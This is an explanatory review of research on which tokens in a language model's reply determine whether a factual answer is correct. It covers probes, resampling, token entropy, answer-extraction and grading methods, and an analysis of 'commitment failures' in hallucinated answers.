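# Which tokens decide whether a language model's answer is factually correct, and what the other facts in the answer do

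## Three senses in which a token can decide an answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When it answers a factual question, most of the tokens are grammar and connecting phrases, and a few carry facts a reader could check, such as a name or a date. Researchers who study hallucination, which here means a factually wrong answer, want to know which of those tokens determine whether the answer is right and what the other facts in it contribute. If errors begin at a few identifiable steps, methods for detecting and correcting them can target those steps.

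A model might answer the question "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" with "It was designed by Jørn Utzon, who was born in Copenhagen." A grader marks "Copenhagen" because the user asked for a city. "Utzon" is also a checkable fact, but the user didn't ask for it, so it is non-decisive factual content, meaning a fact in the response that is not the graded answer. Most of the other words serve a grammatical role.

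In one sense of "decide", "Copenhagen" decides whether the reply is correct and "Utzon" does not, but this may well be false in another sense.

### From a prefix to the next token

At every step the model takes in a prefix, made up of the question $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ already written, and assigns a probability $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to each token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling makes a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The chosen token joins the prefix and the computation runs again, a procedure known as autoregressive generation. The probability of the whole reply is the product over its steps:

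$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Once the model has generated a token such as "Utzon", it can continue from it or contradict it in later tokens, but it cannot remove it from the prefix, even if another architect's name was nearly as probable at that step.

Greedy decoding also doesn't always pick the answer with the most total probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model put about half of its probability on tokens that could start a correct name, with 0.244 on "Saint", 0.131 on "C" and 0.115 on "St". Greedy decoding instead chose "Mos", the start of a competing answer, because that single token had a probability of 0.312. Sampling would have started a correct name about half the time. On average, though, sampling is slightly less accurate. *Collaborative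 decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered 69.7% of trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset correctly with greedy decoding and 66.7% with sampling. The gap was under one percentage point for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The model computes the probabilities from the prefix through a stack of layers, 28 of them in a small model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each layer, it represents every token position by a vector of numbers called the hidden state, written $h_{l,t}$ for layer $l$ and token $t$. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) describes the sequence of these vectors as a trajectory. It starts from a fixed vector for the token itself, each layer revises that vector, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector. The hidden state that produces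 "Copenhagen" is therefore at the word before it, "in". The model computes the hidden state at "Copenhagen" only after it has picked that word and taken it as input.

In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted mix of the information held at that position and earlier ones, never later ones. So the state at "in" can draw on "born", "Utzon" and the question, while the state at "Utzon" can draw on the question but not on "Copenhagen". *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?", where information from "South Carolina" and "capital" reaches the answer through attention. Setting the attention weights on those positions to zero blocks this route without changing the text.

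The rest of each layer, a component called the MLP, works on one position at a time, and earlier research ties it to the recall of stored facts. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, used it to check how far the split between facts and grammar shows up inside a model. They zeroed the output of the MLPs in a run of neighbouring layers and recorded how much log-probability each token lost:

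$$\delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ablated}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the loss was consistently high for answers, entities and numbers, and near zero for function words. Some of this contrast comes from the study design, because Ryu and colleagues chose the layers whose removal hurt answer tokens most.

The question about the opera house doesn't include Utzon's name, so a model that answers it correctly has to connect the building to Utzon and then Utzon to the city. The finished sentence doesn't show whether the model made these connections in its layers before writing anything, or wrote Utzon's name first and then used it to produce the city.

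### By definition, as information, as a cause

A token decides an answer *by definition* if changing it alone changes the grade. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) calls such tokens the exact answer tokens, and its definition ignores whatever the model would have written afterwards. The test is to edit a finished reply and grade it again without rerunning the model. Replacing "Copenhagen" with "Aarhus" makes the answer wrong. Replacing "Jørn Utzon" with "Frank Gehry" adds a false statement, but a grader who looks only for the city still marks the answer correct. Which tokens decide the grade therefore depends on the question and the grading rule as much as on the text. If the question had asked for the architect, the architect's name would decide the grade instead of the city, and a grader who checks every statement would count both.

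A token is *informative* if measurements at its position indicate whether the answer is correct. The measurement can be the probability the model gave the token, or the model's hidden state at that position. Researchers usually read the hidden state with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness. They score these methods by AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer is ranked as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.0. On TriviaQA answers from Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 0.85 at the exact answer tokens and 0.71 at the last token of the reply.

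That lower figure is still far above chance, even though the answer is already written by the last token, so that token cannot have made it right or wrong. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe as testing whether hidden states represent some information, regardless of whether the model uses it for its prediction. A token's position within a name also matters. "Copenhagen" may span several tokens, and *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) argues that the first token of a wrong span carries a stronger signal than the tokens that complete it.

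A token decides *causally* if changing it changes what the model goes on to write. In symbols, one compares the distribution over continuations after the original token $w$ with the distribution after a substitute $w'$:

$$p(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{<t}, w) \quad \text{against} \quad p(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{<t}, w')$$

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example similar to the opera house one. A model answering a question about the British head of state first writes the current year, which is neither requested nor graded. If it writes 2021, it tends to continue with Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, with King Charles. "Utzon" could work in the same way. If "Frank Gehry" were in its place, a model that continues from the name would probably write "Toronto" after "born in", and the answer would be wrong. "Utzon" would then be non-decisive by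 definition but decisive as a cause. "Copenhagen" is the reverse, decisive by definition but able to change almost nothing, because only a full stop follows it.

Whether "Utzon" has this effect has to be tested on each model. The state at "in" can also attend to the question, so a model that has already computed the city might write "Copenhagen" even after the wrong architect's name. The choice of substitute also matters, because inserting an unrelated word such as "coconut" would change the course of almost any text. Bigelow and colleagues therefore swap in only tokens to which the model gave appreciable probability. They still found forks at words with no factual content, such as "that" against "who", and even at punctuation marks. Their model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old, so the examples show that such forks can occur but give little evidence of how common they are today.

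*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) makes the same distinction between information and cause for the first token of an answer. Earlier studies treated that token as a signal of uncertainty or difficulty, but this paper intervenes on it. A generic opening with no information about the answer did not help on the paper's open-ended questions.

### Three positions on where correctness gets settled

Much of the literature on detecting errors assumes that correctness depends on a few answer tokens. Jin and colleagues had a Llama 2 model pick out the names, numbers, dates and factual phrases in its own replies, and about 11% of the labels in the resulting dataset mark such a token. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) also assumes that a few words, such as noun entities, often determine whether a sentence is correct. Both papers take this as a premise. Yeom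 and colleagues come closer to testing it. They aligned 500 sentence-length replies from Qwen3.5-9B at the step that emits the answer, and measured the probability of any token that could start a correct answer at that step and those around it. This probability separated right replies from wrong ones best at the answer step, and did no better than chance two or more steps earlier. That pattern is partly to be expected, because the start of a city's name can get hardly any probability where the grammar calls for a verb.

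An opposing view is that correctness is largely settled before the model writes anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the question to predict whether the coming answer would be right. The probe's AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across six models. A classifier that used only the text of the question beat the probe for five of the six, so a good part of the probe's success may come from telling easy questions from hard ones. The probe did better than the text classifier when trained on TriviaQA and tested on which country a city belongs to, scoring 0.73 to 0.88 against 0.66 to 0.71. On grade-school mathematics problems, neither did much better than chance.

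All of those answers came from decoding at temperature zero, where the question trivially determines the whole reply. Testing whether the answer is settled in advance therefore requires sampling. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, drew 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts the model gave at least two correct and at least two wrong completions, so the prompt alone did not determine whether the answer was correct. Yet the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted how often the model would answer each prompt wrongly, with a correlation of 0.776. These results suggest that the prompt sets the probability of an error, and random sampling determines whether a particular completion contains one. They come from one small model and a short list of prompts that Akarlar wrote to provoke errors.

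Other researchers attribute much of an answer's correctness to the facts that a model writes before the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they reply. They collected the facts in Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning, deleted every statement that gave the answer away, and gave the remaining list back to the model. The model answered correctly more often with this list than with meaningless filler of similar length. Reasoning traces that contained false facts led to correct answers less often. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts ended in a correct answer, against 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the simpler EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

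The filler comparison is evidence of a cause. The percentages alone could reflect question difficulty, since a hard question can produce both a false intermediate fact and a wrong final answer, although Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap when they compared traces for the same question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also concludes that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they already store, with the largest gains where direct recall is weakest. Most questions in these two studies need only one fact. The opera house question needs two, so its answer depends more on "Utzon".

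These positions conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different kinds of evidence. Orgad and colleagues' probe on Mistral-7b-instruct scored 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer tokens. Both scores can be right, but neither shows what would have happened if the text had gone differently. Even an intervention may not show this. When Luo and colleagues blocked attention to the question, they recorded whether a probe's classification of an existing answer changed. Their result concerns how information about correctness reaches the answer, not whether the model would have named a different city.

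The three accounts predict different changes in the chance of a correct answer as the reply grows. Resampling measures this chance by holding the text fixed up to some point, generating many continuations and counting how many are correct. For the opera house question, one would do this after the question, after "Utzon" and after "born in". If the answer is determined before the reply starts, the share of correct continuations should already be near 0 or 1 after the question, and "Utzon" should barely change it. If facts earlier in the reply determine the answer, the share should rise after "Utzon" and fall if "Gehry" replaces it. If the answer tokens themselves are decisive, the share should stay somewhere in the middle until the model generates the city. The pattern need not be the same for every question. In Akarlar's sample, 13 of 14 prompts with a false premise produced both right and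 wrong completions, but only 4 of 14 plain factual prompts did.

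## Marking the factual tokens and grading the answer

Resampling requires counting correct continuations, so a researcher must first define what makes one correct. To compare the effect of "Utzon" with that of "Copenhagen", the researcher also needs a rule for finding each fact in the token sequence. Published studies use quite different rules for both tasks, so their numbers are hard to compare.

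### Extracting the short answer

Taken literally, the definition of exact answer tokens would require editing every token of every reply and grading each result. Orgad and colleagues use it only to check by hand that their automatic method works. When there are only a few possible answers, as in sentiment classification, they find the answer with simple rules. For open questions, they first search the reply for the answer that the dataset lists as correct. If the search fails, they prompt Mistral-7b-Instruct to copy the short answer from the reply, or to output "NO ANSWER" if the reply doesn't address the question. They check that the returned string occurs in the reply, and prompt up to five times to get one that does. They then use a text search to find its token positions.

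They keep four positions: the token before the answer, the answer's first token, its last token and the token after it. If a model splits "Copenhagen" into "Copen" and "hagen", the four positions are "in", "Copen", "hagen" and the full stop. Only the hidden state at "in" is computed before the model picks a city.

With this method, the text search locates most correct answers, while Mistral extracts most wrong ones. If Mistral tended to return longer strings, such as "born in Aarhus", the first position in the extracted answer would fall on different kinds of words in right and wrong replies. A probe could then learn that difference instead of anything about truth. Orgad and colleagues chose the mixture to save computation, and point out that a model could extract every answer. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every answer. In one worked example in their prompt, a reply credits Thomas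 Edison with the telephone, and the model should extract "Thomas Edison".

On 1,000 TriviaQA samples, Orgad and colleagues had four models extract answers from their own replies, with success rates of 95% to 99%. Luo and colleagues checked GPT-4o's output by hand and found that it identified 96.62% of the answers correctly. It also correctly identified 99.92% of the subjects in the questions (such as "South Carolina") and 95.83% of the properties (such as "capital"). The property is harder to identify when a question takes two steps. In the opera house question, it could be "born" alone or both "architect" and "born".

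*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) objects that a deployed system has no reference answers to search for, and often no second model. It instead uses the last token of the reply's first sentence, because models often state the answer early. That works for the running example, but a model that writes "The architect was Jørn Utzon. He was born in Copenhagen." ends its first sentence before it names the city. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) avoids the search by restricting the format. For questions about films, the model must reply with only an actor's name, so the last token of the reply is also the last token of the answer. However, such a reply contains no other facts to study.

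### Marking all the facts, or only the wrong ones

A rule that marks every name and number would pick out both "Jørn Utzon" and "Copenhagen". It works without the question or a reference answer, but it misses answers that are ordinary words, such as occupations.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, also mark people, organisations, places, dates and citations, but they have Claude 4 Sonnet find them and check each one by web search. A human annotator agreed with the model's verdict on 84% of 50 entities. In passages where they had planted errors, the model caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. At those rates, if one entity in ten were wrong, the model would produce more false flags than correct ones. It also sometimes marked whole phrases, such as "at his residence in San Diego".

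Jin and colleagues wanted a more factual model to handle the important tokens, which they call critical tokens. They define these as the few tokens with a disproportionately large influence on how a response is classified. For factuality, they list names, numbers, dates, places and short phrases that describe facts, which a model must reproduce almost exactly to be right. Although the definition is based on influence, the labels are based on the type of content. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote five questions about each of many Wikipedia articles, answered them and listed the critical tokens in its answers. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct or whether changing a marked token changed anything. Under the influence definition, "Utzon" is critical, and "designed" might be too.

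Jin and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model to reproduce the labels. It reached 83.1% accuracy and an F1 score of 80.4. F1 combines the share of marked tokens that are critical with the share of critical tokens that are marked. These scores are possible only if at least a third of the tested tokens were critical, compared with 11% in the whole dataset, so the accuracy may not carry over to ordinary text. Accuracy was lower, at 76.1%, for predicting whether the next token would start a critical span before seeing that token.

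Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, mark errors rather than facts. Their system, TokenHD, prompts several language models, called critics, to copy out the wrong fragments of a solution. A token gets the label 1 from a critic if it overlaps one of these fragments and 0 otherwise. Each of $K$ critics reads the text $C$ times, and the final score of token $i$ is a weighted average:

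$$\bar a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_i^{(k,c)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

For evaluation, a token counts as wrong if its score is above 0.5. Suppose four equally weighted critics read "It was designed by Frank Gehry, who was born in Copenhagen." All four would probably mark "Frank Gehry", for a score of 1. Copenhagen is not Gehry's birthplace, but it is the correct answer to the question, so perhaps two would mark it. Its score would then be exactly 0.5, so it would not count as wrong.

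Min and colleagues compared the averaged labels with labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. Four critics with equal weights reached an F1 of 60.2, and fitting the weights to the stronger models' labels on held-out examples raised it to 78.2. Human raters gave the stronger models' labels 4.63 out of 5 on mathematics and science, but they were judging existing labels with another model's help, not searching for errors from scratch. Min and colleagues trained TokenHD on mathematics and also tested it on science, finance and code, so it is unclear how well critics would agree on names and dates.

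Applied to the running example, these definitions give the following marks. The entries follow from the definitions and are not reported results.

| Method | Reply with "Jørn Utzon" and "Copenhagen" | Reply with "Frank Gehry" and "Copenhagen" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer extraction | Copenhagen | Copenhagen |
| Rule for names and numbers | Jørn Utzon, Copenhagen | Frank Gehry, Copenhagen |
| Critical tokens | both names, perhaps "designed" | both names, perhaps "designed" |
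| Error labels from critics | nothing | Frank Gehry, perhaps Copenhagen |

A study comparing "factual tokens" with the rest would therefore count "Utzon" as factual under two of these methods and as background under the other two.

Any method that uses a second model also has to match that model's output to the original tokens, and models often paraphrase text they should copy. On average, only 64.25% of the fragments from Min and colleagues' critics matched the text exactly. Individual critics ranged from 26.6% to 95.7%, with GPT-4.1 the highest. Asking another model to restore the original wording, in up to three rounds, raised the average to 98.10%. *BALTO* (2026) instead relaxes the search step by step, ignoring differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation. If it can't isolate the smallest wrong part, it marks the whole claim. In "It was designed by Frank Gehry", for example, every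 word would be labeled an error even if only the name was wrong.

### How graders go wrong

The easiest way to grade is to compare the reply with a list of accepted answers, or aliases. Jin and colleagues count a reply as correct if a reference answer appears anywhere in it. Orgad and colleagues also require it to appear before any wrong alternative. They inspected the results and found this rule accurate in almost all cases, except on one dataset that supplies a source text with each question. The rule rejected correct answers there, so they used a language model to grade that dataset. If the accepted answer is "Copenhagen", alias matching would reject "the Danish capital" unless the list included it, and would accept "Utzon was not born in Copenhagen".

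Other studies score the overlap in wording. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order. The running reply has eleven words and shares one with the reference "Copenhagen", which gives a ROUGE-L F1 of about 0.17. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists published detectors that graded answers with cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5, and the reply would fail both. If the reference were the full sentence, a reply with "Aarhus" in place of "Copenhagen" would still score 0.91.

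A judging model, a second language model prompted to grade the reply, handles paraphrase better but can still apply the wrong criterion. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, a reply is a hallucination if it makes even one claim that the reference answers don't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if one of its claims conflicts with the reference answers or is specific, checkable and false.

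The reference "Copenhagen" doesn't support the claim that Utzon designed the building, so the correct reply fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. The reply would fail on both if it named Gehry instead of Utzon.

Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels for 900 answers from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two annotators agreed well on a subset of 300, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Automatic graders agreed with the human labels substantially less than the annotators agreed with each other. For most pairs of judge and answering model, asking the judge to grade factual correctness instead of faithfulness improved agreement and led it to reject fewer correct answers. The judges included recent frontier models, and capability alone did not determine how large the bias was.

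Some studies report much better agreement, but under easier conditions. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark for invented software packages and functions, a judge matched 94% of 138 human labels. The human labellers reviewed every disagreement with the judge before finalizing their labels, which could have raised that figure. Most of the remaining disagreements involved a real package with an invented function, much like an answer that names the correct architect but gives a wrong birthplace. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) found only one grading mismatch in a sample of 100 outputs, caused by a longer paraphrased answer. It required every model to put a single final decision in a box.

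Grading by atomic claims splits the reply into short claims and checks each one. FActScore, which Jin and colleagues use for biographies, reports the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. The correct reply contains two claims, that Utzon designed the building and that he was born in Copenhagen. Replacing "Copenhagen" with "Aarhus" lowers the score to 50%. Replacing "Utzon" with "Gehry" lowers it to zero, even though Copenhagen is the city the user asked for, because the claims are not independent and one wrong name makes both false. Obeso and colleagues avoid this approach because text rewritten as claims can no longer be matched to its original tokens.

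### False and hidden decisive tokens

Suppose a researcher generates 100 continuations after "Utzon" and 100 after "Frank Gehry", and 60 in each group name the right city, Copenhagen (these counts are invented). Changing the architect had no effect on how often the model got the city right, and alias matching correctly passes 60 replies in each group. A judge that fails any reply with a false statement passes 60 in the first group and none in the second, because every reply in the second group already contains the wrong architect. The judge's scores therefore wrongly make "Utzon" look completely decisive for getting the city right.

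A grader can also hide most of a real gap. Suppose 80 of 100 continuations after "Utzon" answer Copenhagen, but only 20 of 100 do after "Gehry", and the other 80 answer Toronto. If 50 of those 80 add "not Copenhagen, as some people think", a grader that accepts the string "Copenhagen" anywhere passes 70 of the "Gehry" replies. The measured gap is then 10 points instead of 60.

Errors that affect both groups equally do less damage. If a grader passes a share $\alpha$ of the wrong answers and fails a share $\beta$ of the right ones, a true success rate $p$ appears as $\hat p = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$, and the gap between two groups becomes

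$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 = (1-\alpha-\beta)(p_1 - p_2)$$

If both error rates are 10%, a 60-point gap is measured as 48 points, and a gap of zero stays at zero on average. A false effect appears only if the error rates differ between the groups. Checking one pooled sample by hand can miss such a difference, so it is safer to check a sample from each group.

### Split, multiple and hedged answers

A single label for a multi-token answer doesn't capture differences between its tokens. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* used human-marked spans with a median length of six to eight tokens. The model's uncertainty distinguished the first wrong token from correct tokens with an AUROC near 0.8, but distinguished later tokens in the span barely better than chance. The error doesn't always start at the beginning of the span, though. In "born in 2002", an example from Obeso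 and colleagues, only the final "02" may be wrong. They therefore train their detector to give a high score to at least one token in a wrong span, rather than to every token.

Some questions have several correct answers. A model asked for a building by Utzon might name both the Sydney Opera House and Bagsværd Church. Under alias matching, replacing either one with a wrong building still leaves a correct answer in the reply, so neither name is an exact answer token by the definition. An extraction model would probably return one or both anyway.

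Marking can also miss words that matter, such as negations. Deleting "not" from "He was not born in Aarhus" reverses the meaning, but a rule for names and numbers never marks it, and an extraction prompt would probably return "Aarhus". Adding "probably" to an answer usually doesn't change its grade under alias matching, but a judge that treats expressed doubt as a separate category might grade it differently.

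A biography has no single fact to grade, so it has no exact answer tokens. Researchers can mark each entity separately or grade the percentage of claims that are true. If the biography makes forty claims, one wrong date lowers the grade by 2.5 percentage points, so the tokens that state any one fact determine only part of the grade.

### Refusals and replies without an answer

Orgad and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both leave out refusals and keep only the replies from which they could extract an answer. This is sensible, because a probe could otherwise score well just by recognising replies that don't answer the question. *CHORD* (2026) first has its judge label each reply as correct, hallucination or abstention, then reduces the three labels to two.

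Discarding these replies can remove real errors. One example in Luo and colleagues' extraction prompt is a question about the Swedish actress who won an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. The reply states that no Swedish actress did, and the prompt gives "NO ANSWER" as the right extraction. Ingrid Bergman did win that award, so the filter would remove a confident factual error. Min and colleagues' filter also drops solutions with a wrong final answer in which the critics found no error, and these may well contain the mistakes that are hardest to locate.

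Dropping replies can also distort a comparison between tokens. In another invented case, 100 continuations after one opening word give 50 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 refusals, and 100 after a different word give 50 correct and 50 wrong. The only difference is that the first word leads to refusals in place of 40 wrong answers. But if the refusals are dropped, the first word appears to raise accuracy from 50% to 83%. Reporting all three counts for each word would prevent this confusion.

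## Finding the decisive step from output probabilities

Resampling 100 continuations at every position in a 30-token reply takes 3,000 generations. A model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, so several studies look for decisive steps in those probabilities, which takes only one run.

### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

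$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69, using natural logarithms, when two tokens have half each. At most steps of a reply it stays close to zero, because the grammar or the start of a word leaves only one likely next token, but at a few steps it rises sharply. Yeom and colleagues show a reply from Qwen3.5-9B in which entropy spikes where the model settles on Britain and again later where it starts the name "Nicola". In long reasoning traces, researchers call these high-entropy positions forking tokens.

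In Yeom and colleagues' 500 sentence-length replies, the step with the highest entropy emitted the answer in only 20% of cases and was within one token of it in 32%. On average, entropy did peak at the answer, and it was higher in wrong replies than in right ones. But the values at that step overlapped too much for entropy there to reliably separate the two groups.

One reason is that entropy also rises when the model chooses between wordings. "It was designed by" and "The architect was" might be equally likely ways to begin the opera house reply, and the choice may not affect which city the reply names. Another is that an answer can have several spellings. The entropy is 0.69 whether the model splits its probability evenly between "Saint" and "St" or between "Copenhagen" and "Aarhus", but only the second split puts the answer in doubt. Entropy can also be close to zero at the step where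 the reply goes wrong, as it is if the model gives "Frank" a probability of 0.99 as the start of the architect's name.

The step with the highest entropy can be decisive even when it falls outside the answer. For example, it could be the first token of "Utzon", which is decisive if the city the model names depends on the architect it names. Entropy alone isn't enough to distinguish this case from a harmless choice of wording.

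### Adding up the spellings of one answer

To separate doubt about the answer from doubt about its spelling, Yeom and colleagues add up the probability of every token that could start the correct answer. They take the accepted aliases from the dataset, typically 5 to 20 per question. They write each alias in its original form, in lower case and capitalised, with and without a leading space, and keep the first token of each version. For an answer $c$, this gives a set $S_c$ of usually 12 to 20 tokens, and the probability mass on that answer at step $t$ is

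$$P_{\text{mass}}(t; c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Computing it requires the correct answer, so it is useful for analysing errors but can't detect them in a deployed system.

In the Saint Basil's Cathedral example, the probabilities of "Saint", "C" and "St" add up to 0.490. Yeom and colleagues give the total for the correct answer as 0.501, so other accepted forms presumably make up the difference. The winning token, "Mos", has a probability of 0.312, which leaves 0.187 for all other tokens. Even if those tokens all led to the same wrong answer as "Mos", the correct answer would still be more probable, by 0.501 to 0.499. A decoding rule that compared answers instead of tokens would therefore have chosen correctly.

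This conclusion depends on counting all of the probability on "C" towards the cathedral, although many other names also start with "C". Yeom and colleagues left out all-capital spellings because single letters would otherwise appear in the sets of many unrelated answers, but "C" was still included, presumably because the tokenizer splits a longer word after its first letter. Without the 0.131 on "C", the total is 0.370, which is still higher than the probability of "Mos" alone, but might not be higher than the combined probability of "Mos" and other ways of starting the same wrong answer.

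Yeom and colleagues also derive a limit on this kind of error. They assume that the model implicitly picks one of $K$ candidate answers and then words it. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the wording of the correct answer starts with a token in $S_c$, and let $\epsilon$ be the highest probability that the wording of any other answer does. Then

$$\left| P_{\text{mass}}(t;c) - p(c \mid x, y_{<t}) \right| \le (1-\gamma) + (K-1)\,\epsilon$$

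The limit is useful when different answers start with different tokens. Suppose instead that the only candidates are Adam Smith and Adam Levine, and that the model always starts either name with "Adam". Then $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ are both 1, and so is the limit. The mass on "Adam Smith" could be 1 even if the model would always go on to write "Levine".

### The 500 long replies

At the step where the model writes its answer, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.92 in right replies and 0.77 in wrong ones. Yeom and colleagues take the 0.77 as evidence that the model often gives the correct answer substantial probability but writes a different one.

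According to their appendix, they found the step by hand, as the position of whatever the model gave as its answer, and kept only replies that clearly named a single answer, right or wrong. By this account, they used the correct aliases only to calculate the mass, so the method isn't circular. It would have been circular if they had searched each reply for tokens from those aliases, because that would have aligned the wrong replies on exactly the places where the correct answer looked likely.

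Another problem is in the appendix, which describes wrong replies from the same model and prompt as having almost no probability on the correct answer at any step, and concludes that the model never gave that answer substantial probability. Values near zero can't average 0.77, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

If the 0.77 average is right, most of these replies must have started like a correct answer. The appendix reports that, in wrong replies, the token the model wrote at this step had an average probability of about 0.78. When that token is outside the correct set, its probability and the probability on the correct answer can add up to at most 1. The two averages add up to 1.55, so the model must have chosen a token from the correct set in at least 55% of the wrong replies.

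### Whether the model had the answer

Yeom and colleagues draw their main results from short answers, where they treat the first token as the commitment step. They gave each model 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the model put a probability mass of at least 0.2 on the correct answer at the first token. Across nine instruction-tuned models, the share of errors that were commitment failures rose from 16% in the smallest to 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows six of the nine models.

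| Model | Questions answered correctly | Commitment failures, as a share of errors | Errors that also began with a token outside the correct set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% |

The rise partly reflects a fall in other errors. From the smallest Llama to the largest, commitment failures rose from 401 to 780, while all other errors fell from 2,158 to 879. The percentages also depend on the cut-off. For the largest Llama, the rate is 54% at a cut-off of 0.1 and 37% at 0.4, though larger models have higher rates at every cut-off.

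Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models often go wrong despite having the answer. However, about 80% of the failures begin with a token that could also start the correct answer. For example, the model writes "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. The first token didn't decide whether these answers were correct, because the right answer was still possible after "Adam". A high probability for "Adam" also doesn't show that the model favoured Smith. A model can put a very high probability mass on tokens that could start the correct answer and still get it wrong. By the counts in the appendix, the grader rejected 31% of the replies from Qwen3.5-9B in which this mass was 0.8 or more.

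The last column of the table gives a stricter count, limited to failures where the model's first token could not start the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, this leaves 170 errors, or 10.2% of the total. Even in these cases, the correct answer was usually the model's second choice. In the median case, the wrong token's probability was 1.45 times the total probability on the correct answer. In the Saint Basil's example, the ratio is 0.62.

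That example is therefore unrepresentative of large instruction-tuned models. In the median strict failure of Llama-3.1-70B, a single token held 99% of the correct answer's probability, so it was hardly split between spellings. Yeom and colleagues grouped the 50 most probable tokens by answer and chose the best group. This corrected 2.4% of the model's strict failures, or about four of the 3,000 replies. It corrected 5.7% of strict failures in the base version, which has had no instruction tuning and splits its probability more.

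In Qwen3.5-9B, strict failures had less total probability on the correct answer than correct replies did, with averages of about 0.26 and 0.79 in the paper's appendix. The main text gives a different impression because it describes the two groups as having the same total, spread over more spellings in the failures, when both groups were only required to have a total of at least 0.2. The most probable correct token averaged 0.26 in strict failures and 0.78 in correct replies. Part of that gap follows from the definition of a strict failure, in which a wrong token is more probable than every correct one, so each correct token must be below 0.5.

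Instruction tuning seems to raise the probability that models assign to the wrong token in these errors. In strict failures, the average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models, but only from 0.26 to 0.33 in the base versions. Commitment failures still made up roughly 40% of errors in the largest base models, about the same share as in the instruction-tuned ones.

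### Low accuracy and the grading rule

The models in this study answer surprisingly few questions correctly, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 32.8%. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) reports 64% for the same model on TriviaQA alone. NQ-Open may be harder, and the grading differs, since Yeom and colleagues match aliases while Gabriel and Wang use a judging model. Still, if half of the 3,000 questions came from TriviaQA and the model got 64% of those right, it would have to score below 2% on NQ-Open to average 32.8%. Yeom and colleagues don't explain the low scores.

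A grader that rejects correct answers would create false commitment failures. Suppose the alias list contains only "Saint Basil's Cathedral" and the model replies "Saint Basil's". The model gives the correct answer high probability and the first token is in the correct set, but the reply contains no complete alias, so it would count as a case where the model started correctly and then went wrong.

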